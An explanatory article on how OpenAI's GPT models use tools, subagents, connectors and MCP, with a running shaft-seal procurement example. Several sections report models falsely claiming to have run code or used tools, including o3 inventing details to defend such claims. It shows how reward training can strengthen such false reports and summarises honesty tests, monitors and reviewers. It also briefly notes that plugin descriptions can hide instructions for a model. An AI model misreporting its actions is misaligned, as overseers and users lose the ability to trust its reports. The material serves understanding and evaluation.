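# Compound AI systems: how OpenAI's GPT models came to use tools, other models and subagents

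## What a compound AI system is

A compound AI system answers a request with several interacting parts, such as a language model, a search engine and a program that runs code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, began as something close to a single model behind a text box. By December 2026, a request to ChatGPT could pass through several models, a web browser and the user's own email account, and another model could check a message before it is sent.

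On its own, a language model only takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model uses only the input text, called the *context*, and the numerical weights it learned in training. Newer models also accept images and sound, but the principle is the same.

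A bare model cannot look anything up. If a user asks for today's copper price and the context does not contain it, the model can only produce a plausible figure. It also cannot act, so it can write "I have sent the email" when no email has been sent. And it cannot check its work against the world. It can write a program and predict what the program will print, but someone has to run the program to find out whether the prediction is right. A user can make up for these limits by pasting in the price, sending the email, running the code and reporting the error, and a compound system automates those steps.

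### The 2024 argument for building systems

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components" in their essay *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. The components include repeated calls to a model, outside tools, and retrievers, programs that find relevant documents. They published the essay that February on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, when most attention was on the next model and its size.

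The definition is broad enough to include a program that puts the same question to one model 32 times and compares the answers, or a chatbot with a content filter. By this standard, almost every commercial assistant is a compound system, so it is more useful to ask what parts a product has and which part controls the others. The essay distinguishes systems controlled by ordinary code from those controlled by the model, a distinction that matters for OpenAI's later work. Google's AlphaCode 2 was controlled by code. It generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them in a sequence fixed by engineers. The essay's example of model control is ChatGPT Plus, the paid version at the time, where the model's output determined when to call the web browser, the Python interpreter or the image generator.

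Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to build compound systems instead of just waiting for a better model. The first is that improving a system can yield more for the same effort than further training. Suppose the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that samples many programs from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%, and engineers can revise a system far faster than they can repeat a training run. These figures are illustrative, but simple arithmetic makes them credible. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, and a test reliably picks out a correct program, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 83% for five attempts. Trying again doesn't help if the model always solves the same 30% of problems and never the rest, and without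 a good test nobody can tell which program is correct.

The essay also gives a real case from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. When Google's researchers showed its Gemini model five worked examples and took a single answer, it scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under the same procedure. When they instead sampled 32 answers with written-out reasoning and took the most common one wherever enough agreed, Gemini scored 90.04%. The ranking depended on the engineering around the model, and Zaharia and colleagues noted that people had questioned the comparison with a single call to GPT-4 for that reason.

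Their second reason is that a model's training data is fixed, so the model needs search or retrieval to use this morning's news. It also needs a system around it to respect access rights, because training exposes it to the whole data set and cannot restrict it to the files each user may see. Price matters too, since a model on its own offers one level of quality at one cost. Inline code suggestions need something cheaper than the best model, while a client who wants a correct legal opinion would gladly pay a few dollars instead of a few cents, and only a system can make use of the extra money.

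The remaining reason is control. Training influences a model's behaviour but can almost never guarantee that the model will avoid a given action, whereas a developer can filter outputs, require citations or check facts automatically. OpenAI's later figures partly support this. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for OpenAI's September 2026 model, includes results on an internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% when a second model reviewed its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% alone and 1.8% with the reviewer. Adding a reviewer to the old model therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that the new model achieved alone, which is a strong result in favour of building systems. But the new model alone still scored better than the old one with a reviewer, so waiting for a better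 model was also reasonable.

Several of the essay's writers had a commercial interest in the subject because they worked at Databricks, which sells software for building compound systems. Their Databricks colleagues supplied the essay's usage figures, finding that 60% of the language model applications they looked at used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. The essay's forecast that compound systems would remain the best way to get results has nonetheless held for OpenAI's products, none of which has gone back to a model on its own. But more of the engineering that Zaharia and colleagues expected people to do, including the control logic, now happens in the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a model that writes small programs while it works to call tools, filter what they return and choose the next step, so developers no longer have to script each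 step.

They also described three difficulties with compound systems. The first is design. Even a system with just a retriever and a model can be built in an enormous number of ways, and the parts have to share limited resources. If an answer must arrive within 100 milliseconds, engineers have to decide whether to give the retriever 20 and the model 80, or the reverse. The second is tuning. Engineers can train a single neural network from end to end because its output varies smoothly with its weights, so they can use calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight. This doesn't work through a search engine, so the model has to learn by some other method which queries suit that search engine. The third is monitoring. Counting a spam filter's mistakes is easy, but an agent that does the same job in a varying number of steps, with outside calls along the way, leaves a long record in which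 the fault could be anywhere.

Security was the last topic and got two sentences, on how even a combination as simple as a chatbot with a content filter can create risks that the individual models do not have. Such a brief treatment was reasonable when most systems only returned text, but it is not enough for systems that can spend money or delete files.

### The parts

The *model* is the trained network that turns a context into output. OpenAI sells several models. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra when speed and cost matter more, and GPT-6 Luna for simple, high-volume tasks.

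The *harness* is the software around the model. It builds the context, runs the tool calls and decides when to stop. *Tools* are the functions it makes available, such as web search, a Python interpreter, or the mouse and keyboard of a virtual computer. A *tool call* is structured output that names one of these functions and gives its arguments. The model does not run the function itself. The same guide tells developers, "Your application still executes the tool". Because results depend heavily on the harness, a benchmark score applies to a model in a particular setting. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently from the models in its published evaluations because the instructions and available tools differ.

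A *connector* lets the model read information or take actions in an outside service, such as a mailbox or a stock database. OpenAI has renamed its connectors several times and, as of 2026, calls them plugins. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026).

A *router* selects which model, or how much reasoning, to use for a request. Users can also choose for themselves, and many now have to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 14 September the company ended automatic switching from its quick mode to its reasoning mode for Plus and Pro subscribers, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety.

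An *agent* is a model that calls tools in a loop until it judges the task finished. The *root agent* receives the user's task and may create *subagents* to do parts of it. GPT-5.6's highest setting, ultra, runs four agents in parallel by default.

*Reviewers* approve or block an action before it happens. The user is the reviewer when a *confirmation policy* (instructions about when an agent must stop and get approval) requires it. Another model can also be the reviewer, which OpenAI calls *auto-review*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes auto-review as a check on important actions in connected tools, meant to prevent sensitive information from being shared without authorisation. *Monitors* read an agent's reasoning or actions and raise an alert. They don't have to be able to block anything, but the ones that watch GPT-6 Astra can also stop its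 work.

### OpenAI's steps from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's early tools mostly fetched information. Tools that change things in the user's accounts, and agents that hand work to other agents, became central later.

- December 2021: WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web through a text-only browser and to cite what it found.
- March 2023: plugins, through which ChatGPT could call a browser, a Python interpreter and other companies' services.
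- June 2023: function calling, which let developers offer GPT models functions of their own.
- January and February 2025: Operator, an agent that clicks through websites, and Deep Research, an agent that searches and writes reports.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent, which combined the two; until then, as The Decoder noted, Operator could not analyse data and Deep Research could not interact with websites.
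- August 2025: GPT-5, with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model.
- First half of 2026: GPT-5.4, with what 9to5Mac describes as built-in computer use.
- 9 July 2026: general release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after a limited preview, together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations, with extra monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions.
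- 29 September 2026: dots, agents that keep working between conversations, each on a cloud computer of its own.
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work.
- 2 December 2026: dots for ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, which OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

WebGPT ran when someone asked it a question, and it returned an answer with references. A dot looks for useful work even when nobody has given it any. While it does so, according to Riley, it can read what is in the owner's connected apps but can't edit anything there or send messages.

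Users can sometimes see a compound system's internal workings. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI from an early tester, Theo Browne, who found that the new model managed large numbers of subagents fairly well. Browne had asked it to build a new level for a video game. After two hours, the work stopped for a question about which of two video files one of the system's internal reviewers should write to. Browne had no way of knowing the answer.

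### Two offers and an order

Suppose an employee of a water pump manufacturer receives two emailed offers for shaft seals and asks the assistant to compare them, check the stock and order 400 seals from whichever supplier makes more sense. One supplier, Alder, charges $9.20 a seal and promises delivery in seven days. The other, Birch, charges $8.50 and needs three weeks. The firm has 150 seals left and uses 15 a day. Ordering from Birch would save $280 but leave the factory without seals for eleven days, which can't be worked out from the emails alone.

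Specialist agents with their own credentials are not far from actual use. Riley reports that OpenAI tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing. One outside tester had forgotten to bill a publication. The agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

In the pump firm's case, the harness first puts the employee's message into a context, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A router, or the employee's own choice from a menu, determines which model gets the request and how much reasoning it may use. That model, now the root agent, outputs a call to search the mailbox, and the harness runs the search through the email connector and adds the two offers to the context. The root agent may give each offer to a subagent, which reads the terms and sends back a summary. Meanwhile, the root agent queries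 the stock database through another connector and uses the Python tool to calculate the totals and the day the seals will run out. It then uses these results to draft an order to Alder for $3,680. The confirmation policy requires approval for purchases, so the work pauses until the employee has read and approved the draft. Auto-review then has a second model compare the order with the original request and either block it or let it through. If the order goes through, the harness submits it through the purchasing connector, Alder's system returns an order number, and the assistant tells the employee that the purchase has been made. Throughout, a monitor reads the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and it should raise an alert if an agent starts opening mail unrelated to the seals.

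## How a model calls a tool, and how it learned to

To check how many shaft seals are left, the model in the pump firm's assistant outputs a tool call, and the firm's own software runs the query and returns the answer. OpenAI also calls this "function calling". Its models search the web, run Python and click on screens in much the same way.

### One call from start to finish

The developer begins by describing the tool. In its function calling guide, OpenAI asks for a name, an explanation of when and how to use the function, and a JSON Schema for its arguments. JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields and values, and a JSON Schema lists the fields that a piece of JSON must have and what each may contain. For the stock check, the definition could be:

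```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_stock",
  "description": "Look up one part. Gives units in stock and average daily use.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "part_number": { "type": "string" },
      "site": { "type": "string", "enum": ["factory", "service_depot"] }
    },
    "required": ["part_number", "site"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
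  "strict": true
}
```

The `enum` entry limits `site` to two values, and `strict` tells OpenAI to enforce the schema.

OpenAI's servers add the definition to the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the context) in a syntax that the model learned in training. The definition takes up space in the context, and the developer pays for it as input. The code behind `get_stock` never enters the context, so the model has only the definition to work from, and a misleading description leads to misuse. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly from the definition alone.

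By now the context also contains the employee's request and the two offers, both for part SS-40. The model produces tokens as it always does, but this time they form a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_stock_1",
  "name": "get_stock",
  "arguments": "{\"part_number\":\"SS-40\",\"site\":\"factory\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the database yet. The application finds the function with that name, decodes the arguments, runs its query and sends back the result with the same `call_id`, which shows which call the result belongs to:

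```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_stock_1",
  "output": "{\"in_stock\":150,\"used_per_day\":15}"
}
```

The developer chooses the format of the output, which is usually a string containing JSON, plain text or an error code. The model reads this string like any other text. A clear error message lets the model correct the part number and try again.

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the second request must include the tool definitions, the employee's message, the call and its result, or point to a copy that OpenAI has stored. With a reasoning model, the application must also return the reasoning that came with the call. The model can now calculate that 150 seals at 15 a day will last ten days. It may answer or output another call, for instance to check the delivery terms. The harness repeats the cycle until a response contains a final message and no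 calls, or until the cycle reaches a limit set by the developer. In one of OpenAI's sample programs for operating a computer, the limit is 20 responses, after which the program stops with an error.

Each tool result stays in the context, so a long task can fill it. Usually, the model then summarises the session and continues from the summary, but the summary may leave out why an earlier attempt failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier contexts, including old tool results, as OpenAI explained when it launched the model.

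By default, the model may make no calls, one call or several. A developer can override this by requiring at least one call, forcing a particular function, restricting the model to some of the tools or forbidding calls. The pump firm could force `get_stock` before every order, which would guarantee a stock check but not that the model looked up the right part.

### What a valid call can still get wrong

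Ordinary software needs input in an exact format, so a missing bracket or a misspelt field name is enough to make a call fail. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, in the company's tests with complicated schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training a newer model, GPT-4o, to understand such schemas raised the figure to 93%. This was still too low for software that makes thousands of calls a day, so OpenAI added a constraint that raised it to 100%.

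The constraint works on one token at a time. OpenAI first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define every valid output. After each token, its software works out which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*i*) is the probability that the model gives to token *i*, the new probability of an allowed token is

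*p′*(*i*) = *p*(*i*) / Σ *p*(*j*), where the sum runs over all *j* in *A*.

The set of allowed tokens changes as the output grows. An opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field name. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can keep track of brackets nested to any depth, because simpler methods can fail on deeply nested data. Preparing a new schema usually takes less than ten seconds, and the software then keeps the result for later requests.

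The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit in the middle of the JSON. In 2024 it also did not cover several calls made at once, but OpenAI's current guide mentions that problem only for models that customers have trained further.

The more serious limitation is that the constraint applies only to the form of the call. Suppose the pump firm keeps its seals in a third place, a consignment store, which the schema leaves out. If the sites were single tokens, the model might give "consignment" a probability of 95%, "factory" 3% and "service_depot" 2%. The constraint removes the first option and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The application then receives a valid query about the factory, with no sign that the model had given the factory a probability of only 3%.

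Strict mode requires the schema to list every field as required, so a model that has started a call must put something in `part_number` even if no message contains a part number. The model could have asked the employee for it first, but the format doesn't require it to. Developers can let the model leave the field empty by allowing the value `null`.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, said that constraining output also makes failures "rarer but more catastrophic". A confused model can get stuck in a loop, printing technically valid text. OpenAI's guide has a similar warning about custom tools, which take free text instead of JSON. Developers can write a grammar for that text, but if the grammar is badly designed, the output may follow every rule and still be overlong, repetitive and wrong.

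Developers can reduce these errors by leaving less to the model. OpenAI advises them not to ask the model for arguments that the application already has. If a customer has selected an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number. If a light switch function has separate `on` and `off` arguments, the model can set both to true. A single field with two permitted values prevents this. But a schema for purchase orders can only require the price to be a number, so the application has to compare the order with the offer to catch an order to Alder at Birch's price of $8.50.

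### More tools and fewer round trips

Making one call at a time is simple but slow. If the stock query and a mailbox search each take two seconds, running them in sequence takes four seconds and needs an extra request to the model in between. Parallel calling lets the model output both calls in one response. The application runs them together and uses the `call_id` values to match each result to its call. This works only when neither call needs the other's result. If the assistant has to look up a part number before it can query that part's stock, it must make the two calls in separate responses.

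Large sets of tools use more context and give the model more chances to choose badly. If a firm has 300 functions and each definition takes 150 tokens, the definitions take up 45,000 tokens before the user types anything. OpenAI loosely recommends offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

Tool search, available since GPT-5.4, keeps most definitions out of the context until the model needs them. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that developers put related functions into groups, and the model at first sees only each group's name and description. If a user asks for a customer's open orders, the model outputs a search call that names the customer-management group. OpenAI's software then adds the full definition of `list_open_orders` to the context, and the model calls the function as usual. If the firm's 300 functions form 40 groups with 30-token descriptions, the context starts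 with 1,200 tokens of descriptions, and loading one group of eight functions adds another 1,200.

New definitions go at the end of the context, so OpenAI can reuse its processing of everything before them. The developer's own application can also run the search, for example when the available tools depend on which customer is asking. In either case, the search adds a step and can miss the right tool. If the stock function is in a group with the vague description "internal utilities", the model may never load it.

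Programmatic tool calling deals with bulky results. Without it, every result passes through the context even if the model needs only a total. With it, the model writes a short JavaScript program that makes the calls and processes what comes back. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* uses a comparison of inventory and demand for one product as its example. In condensed form, the program is:

```javascript
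const sku = "sku_123";
const [inv, dem] = await Promise.all([
  tools.get_inventory({ sku }),
  tools.get_demand({ sku })
]);
const shortage = Math.max(dem.requested_units - inv.available_units, 0);
text(JSON.stringify({ sku, shortage }));
```

OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment with no network access. The program pauses at the two tool calls, and OpenAI passes them to the developer's application, which runs them and returns 42 units available and 31 requested. The program then resumes and calculates the shortage as max(31 − 42, 0), which is zero. OpenAI's full version also returns the two input figures so the model can cite them as evidence. This saves very little for a single product, but if the pump firm wanted to find shortages among 600 parts, the program could make 1,200 lookups and return a list of a dozen.

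The drawback is that the model does not read the intermediate results. If the record for the seals contained a note that 40 had failed inspection, a program that read only `available_units` would ignore it. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls when the model has to evaluate each result before choosing its next step, and when a tool's output is unpredictable. It also recommends them for actions that change data or need approval.

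OpenAI also advises that, when a tool changes something, repeating a call should not repeat its effect. If the connection fails just after Alder's system has accepted an order, a program that retries could buy 800 seals instead of 400. The purchasing function can prevent this by recognising the second request as a copy of the first.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced asynchronous calls for slow tools. An ordinary call stops the model's turn until the result arrives, but after an asynchronous call the model can reason, call other tools or answer another part of the request while the application works. In an example from OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, the model starts price lookups for two products and labels each one. When it needs to compare the prices, it calls a wait function with both labels. The application returns the prices, $12 and $15, before the message that the wait is over. Otherwise,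 the model could resume work with no prices to compare.

The same method lets an agent keep working after it asks its user a question. For example, it can ask whether a report is for executives or engineers and gather facts while it waits for the answer. But a model that writes before its results arrive might guess them. In its sample weather lookup, OpenAI instructs the model to use the actual result and never invent one.

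### Using a screen

Many programs have no function that a developer can offer to a model. The pump firm's freight company, for example, may accept bookings only through its website. Computer use lets the model operate such programs through the same interface that a person uses. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the application sends the model a task, receives a list of mouse and keyboard actions, carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model returns no more actions.

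One example in OpenAI's current guide uses a made-up parcel page, where the model has to open a section called "Show pickup details" and report the locker and the code. The application allows only screenshots and left clicks, and the clicks must land within the rectangle that the section's heading occupies. Unlike a stock query, a click can hit the wrong target if the page has moved since the application approved the action, so the application measures the rectangle again just before each click.

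Separate actions are also slow, because the model has to look at the screen again after every few clicks. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code to control the mouse or the browser, so that one call can fill in a whole form or repeat an action until a page loads. The model still takes screenshots to see what the code has done.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and took an estimated 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra still missed more than a quarter of the available marks, so a direct function call is a better choice wherever one exists.

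### From imitation to reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's first well-known work on tool use, taught GPT-3 to use a text-only browser by copying people. The browser had a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage and ending the search. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the page, and it output one command. The browser ran the command and produced a new summary. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

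People first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict each person's next command from the summary on the screen. This taught the model to operate the browser but not to judge which of two competent answers was better.

For that, the researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person read two answers to one question and chose between them. They used these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. It estimates the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B as

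1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The researchers first used the scores to pick the best of 64 generated answers. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes repeated attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitating model's single answer in 68% of comparisons, and they preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to the imitating model's in 58%.

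WebGPT's final version therefore combined imitation with selecting one answer from 64. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the model's citations for the Reddit comparison, but readers saw its sources in the comparison with the demonstrators. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model could select sources that readers would find convincing even if those sources did not represent the evidence fairly.

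WebGPT could use only the commands of its one browser. When OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, it trained versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when any function defined in the context would help, and to output JSON matching its definition. The pump firm can therefore invent `get_stock` and have a model use it without further training. OpenAI still trains its models on particular arrangements of tools. For example, it recommends grouping functions for tool search partly because it has mostly trained its models to search groups.

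Reinforcement learning became central with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI said this training had taught o3 both how to use tools and when to use them. It has published few details, but the general method is well known. The model attempts a task many times with working tools, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then raises the probability of every token the model produced in the better attempts and lowers the probability of those it produced in the worse ones. In a simple version, the change is proportional to *R* − *R̄*, the attempt's score minus the average score. This adjustment normally excludes the text that the tools returned, because the model did not write it.

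With this method, the model can learn habits that no demonstrator showed it. Suppose it attempts the seal order ten times. In three attempts it checks the stock and correctly chooses Alder, and in five it chooses Birch because Birch is cheaper. In the other two it chooses Alder by luck, and in one of these it falsely writes that it has checked the stock. If the grader looks only at the choice of supplier, the five correct attempts score 1, the rest score 0 and the average is 0.5. Training then strengthens the real stock checks, as intended, but it strengthens the false claim by the same amount because that attempt also scored 1.

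A grader with access to the tool calls could penalise the false sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes changes throughout training, including changes to how OpenAI grades reinforcement learning. It also describes penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions. It does not explain how much each change contributed.

### Wrong tools, invented arguments and false reports

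A model tends to choose the wrong tool when two tools have overlapping descriptions. OpenAI gives the example of a company with one search function for its customer records and another for its support tickets. At the pump firm, a query to the purchasing records might return 400 seals that are on order but not yet in the building. The model could then reason correctly from that figure and still recommend the slower supplier.

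Invented arguments can be just as hard to notice. If the emails mention only a "40 mm shaft seal", the model may fill in SS-40 as the part number. The database will reject that number if it doesn't exist, but if SS-40 is a different seal, the database will return a real stock level for the wrong part. In both this case and the previous one, the application has a record of the call, so a person can check it and find the mistake.

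When a model falsely claims to have used a tool, there is no call to inspect. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) at the research laboratory Transluce tested o3 without a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it frequently made up more details to defend them. The researchers found this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in models such as GPT-4o.

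They suggested several causes. One was training that rewards correct final answers, as in the seal example. Another was that OpenAI removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context between turns. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model could no longer see that work and may have made up a plausible account instead. Neither explanation was proven. The test is also weak evidence of how often o3 misled ordinary ChatGPT users, because in ChatGPT it usually had Python. OpenAI has since partly addressed the second problem. Developers must now return the model's reasoning along with tool results, and OpenAI also offers a way to preserve reasoning across calls.

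OpenAI later tested its own models for false reports in two ways. The first test used coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as a claim that the model had run a check when it had not, or that it was still working in the background when it was not. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI left out the standard instructions that discourage such reports in its products, so the test measures how the models behave without them, not how often users encounter false reports.

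The second, simpler test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails if its final message does not admit that the search failed. In the part of the system card about dots, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%, both at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 49 times as high, but the main text of the same card gives a ratio of ten.

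The likely reason is that OpenAI changed the test. The main text dates from 3 September, and OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of both honesty tests on 22 September, a week before it added the figures for dots. OpenAI does not say how the update affected the scores. In the later figures, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time. A tenfold gap would put Astra at about 7.8%. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the version of the test, but it is large in both.

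GPT-6 Astra's failure rate also varied with the setting. When OpenAI gave it a simulated time budget, as it does for dots, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%, with no clear trend as the budget increased from four minutes to a year. Even 3% matters for an agent that works all day, because if it did a hundred tasks with a broken search tool, it would give about three users an answer that hides the problem.

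An application can catch some false reports without relying on the model's own account. Every real call leaves a record, so when a model reports having looked up the stock, software can check for a matching call to `get_stock`. For actions, it can check the result directly. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model creates a visitor badge. The program then reads the page and reports an error if the badge is missing, regardless of the model's final message.

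## Plugins, connectors and apps: linking a model to outside services

The pump firm wrote `get_stock` and runs it on its own computers, but Google hosts the employee's mailbox and Alder runs the ordering site. To use outside services like these, ChatGPT needs a description that the model can read, an address to send calls to, and proof that the employee has allowed access. OpenAI has offered several ways to set this up since 2023, and has used the word "plugin" for two of them.

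### From the 2023 plugin to MCP

Each of the first plugins consisted of a web service and two files written by the company that ran it. One file, a manifest, gave the plugin's name and a description written for the model. The other, an OpenAPI specification, was a machine-readable list of the requests the service accepted and the fields each one needed. The service's code stayed on the company's server, and ChatGPT sent the arguments of each call there.

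Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data hosted in Datasette*, described building the plugin the day after OpenAI announced the feature. Willison's Datasette software already accepted database queries over the web, and GPT models could already write such queries, so the work was mainly to describe Datasette to the model. Rickard (2023), in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, pointed out that plugins did not depend on a particular model, so they should keep working when OpenAI changed models. Rickard also noted that a plugin's description was a good place to hide instructions for the model.

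Custom GPTs followed in November 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the original plugins the next spring. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, reference files and, optionally, *actions*, which are links to outside services. The GPT's builder described the service but did not have to own it. The service still ran on its owner's server and received the relevant parts of what the user had typed. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that builders cannot read users' conversations, but also that OpenAI does not audit or control what outside services do with the data. A builder who also ran the service would therefore receive whatever ChatGPT sent to it.

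OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. In the affected Enterprise workspaces, nobody has been able to create one since 26 October 2026, and most existing ones are due to stop working on 11 December. OpenAI says it is retiring them because its new plugins combine instructions, files and connected apps, whereas a custom GPT could use apps or actions but not both. Drio's *ChatGPT Plugins vs Custom GPTs vs MCP Apps*, a software vendor's account, also cites the confusing names as a reason. OpenAI's migration process converts a GPT's instructions, but Pickaxe, another vendor, warns that builders have to rebuild their actions separately.

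The replacement for actions is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in November 2024. A shared standard reduces the work of connecting five assistants to 200 services from as many as 1,000 separate adapters to 205 implementations of the protocol, one for each assistant and service. OpenAI announced apps built on MCP in October 2025. By then, according to Drio, dozens of other AI products supported the protocol, so a developer could write one server for all of them.

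An MCP server answers two main kinds of request. When ChatGPT sends `tools/list`, the server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool. When ChatGPT sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, the server runs the tool and returns the result. The service's developer writes the descriptions and normally hosts the server, although some servers run on the user's own computer and OpenAI can host others. Developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface can attach a server with a few lines giving its address, a label, a short description and an approval rule. In an example from OpenAI, the server searches OpenAI's documentation and the approval rule is "never", so the model can use the server without a person's approval, which is reasonable for public documents but would be reckless for a server that places orders.

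Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* describes how OpenAI renamed ChatGPT's connectors "apps" once they could do more than fetch data. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI moved the app directory into a new plugin directory, which ChatGPT and Codex share. An *app* is now the link to one service, such as Gmail. A *plugin* is a package that can contain apps, *skills* (written instructions for a kind of task) or both. The pump firm could make a purchasing plugin from its mailbox app, its stock app and a skill explaining how it compares offers. Removing a plugin from Codex leaves its apps connected, and the user has to disconnect them in ChatGPT.

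An app can receive more than the arguments of a call. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories from earlier conversations, and the user's IP address, browser details, language and approximate location, though not every app receives all of these. Once the app has received the data, its provider's own privacy policy applies.

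### Connecting the mailbox

Before the assistant can read the two offers, the employee has to connect the mailbox. Gmail uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without handing over the password. The connection takes five steps:

1. The employee selects Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, and ChatGPT sends the browser to Google's login page with a list of the rights it wants. Each of these rights is a *scope*.
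2. The employee signs in on Google's page, which shows the requested scopes.
3. If the employee agrees, Google sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a short-lived code.
4. ChatGPT exchanges the code for an *access token*, a string that works like a key to this account with these rights.
5. The harness attaches the token to each later request, and Google checks it before returning any mail.

Someone who intercepted the code in step 3 could try to exchange it before ChatGPT does. *Authentication*, OpenAI's guide for developers of MCP servers, requires a protection against this. At the start, ChatGPT generates a random secret *v* and sends only a scrambled version, *h* = SHA-256(*v*). To exchange the code, ChatGPT has to present *v*, and the login server checks that scrambling it gives *h*. A thief who has the code and *h* can't work backwards to *v*, and so can't exchange the code.

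The guide also requires each token to name the server it is for. A token issued for Alder's server names that server, so the pump firm's purchasing server can reject it. The rule doesn't help if Alder's server gets hold of a token issued for the purchasing server and uses it there, because that token should look valid. The outside service must check the name, signature, expiry date and scopes on every request. If it skips these checks, it may accept expired or misdirected tokens, and ChatGPT can't make up for that.

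To connect iCloud Mail, the user instead creates a password with Apple just for this connection and enters it during setup.

### More access than the task needs

Comparing two offers only requires reading. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do, and offers several for Gmail:

| Scope | What it allows | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | Restricted |
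| `gmail.send` | Send email | Sensitive |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently without going through the trash | Restricted |
| `mail.google.com` | All of this, plus immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

Google classes reading a whole mailbox as "restricted", a stricter category than the one it uses for sending mail. This makes sense because a mailbox can contain years of contracts and password resets.

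ChatGPT requests `gmail.modify`, the only Gmail scope that OpenAI lists for administrators. Notebookcheck drew attention to how much this scope covers. An employee who wants two emails compared gives ChatGPT a token that can also send email in the employee's name. This is understandable, since many users want ChatGPT to send replies and a single scope saves them from logging in again. But it means that OpenAI's own software, rather than Google, has to enforce the difference between reading and writing for this connection.

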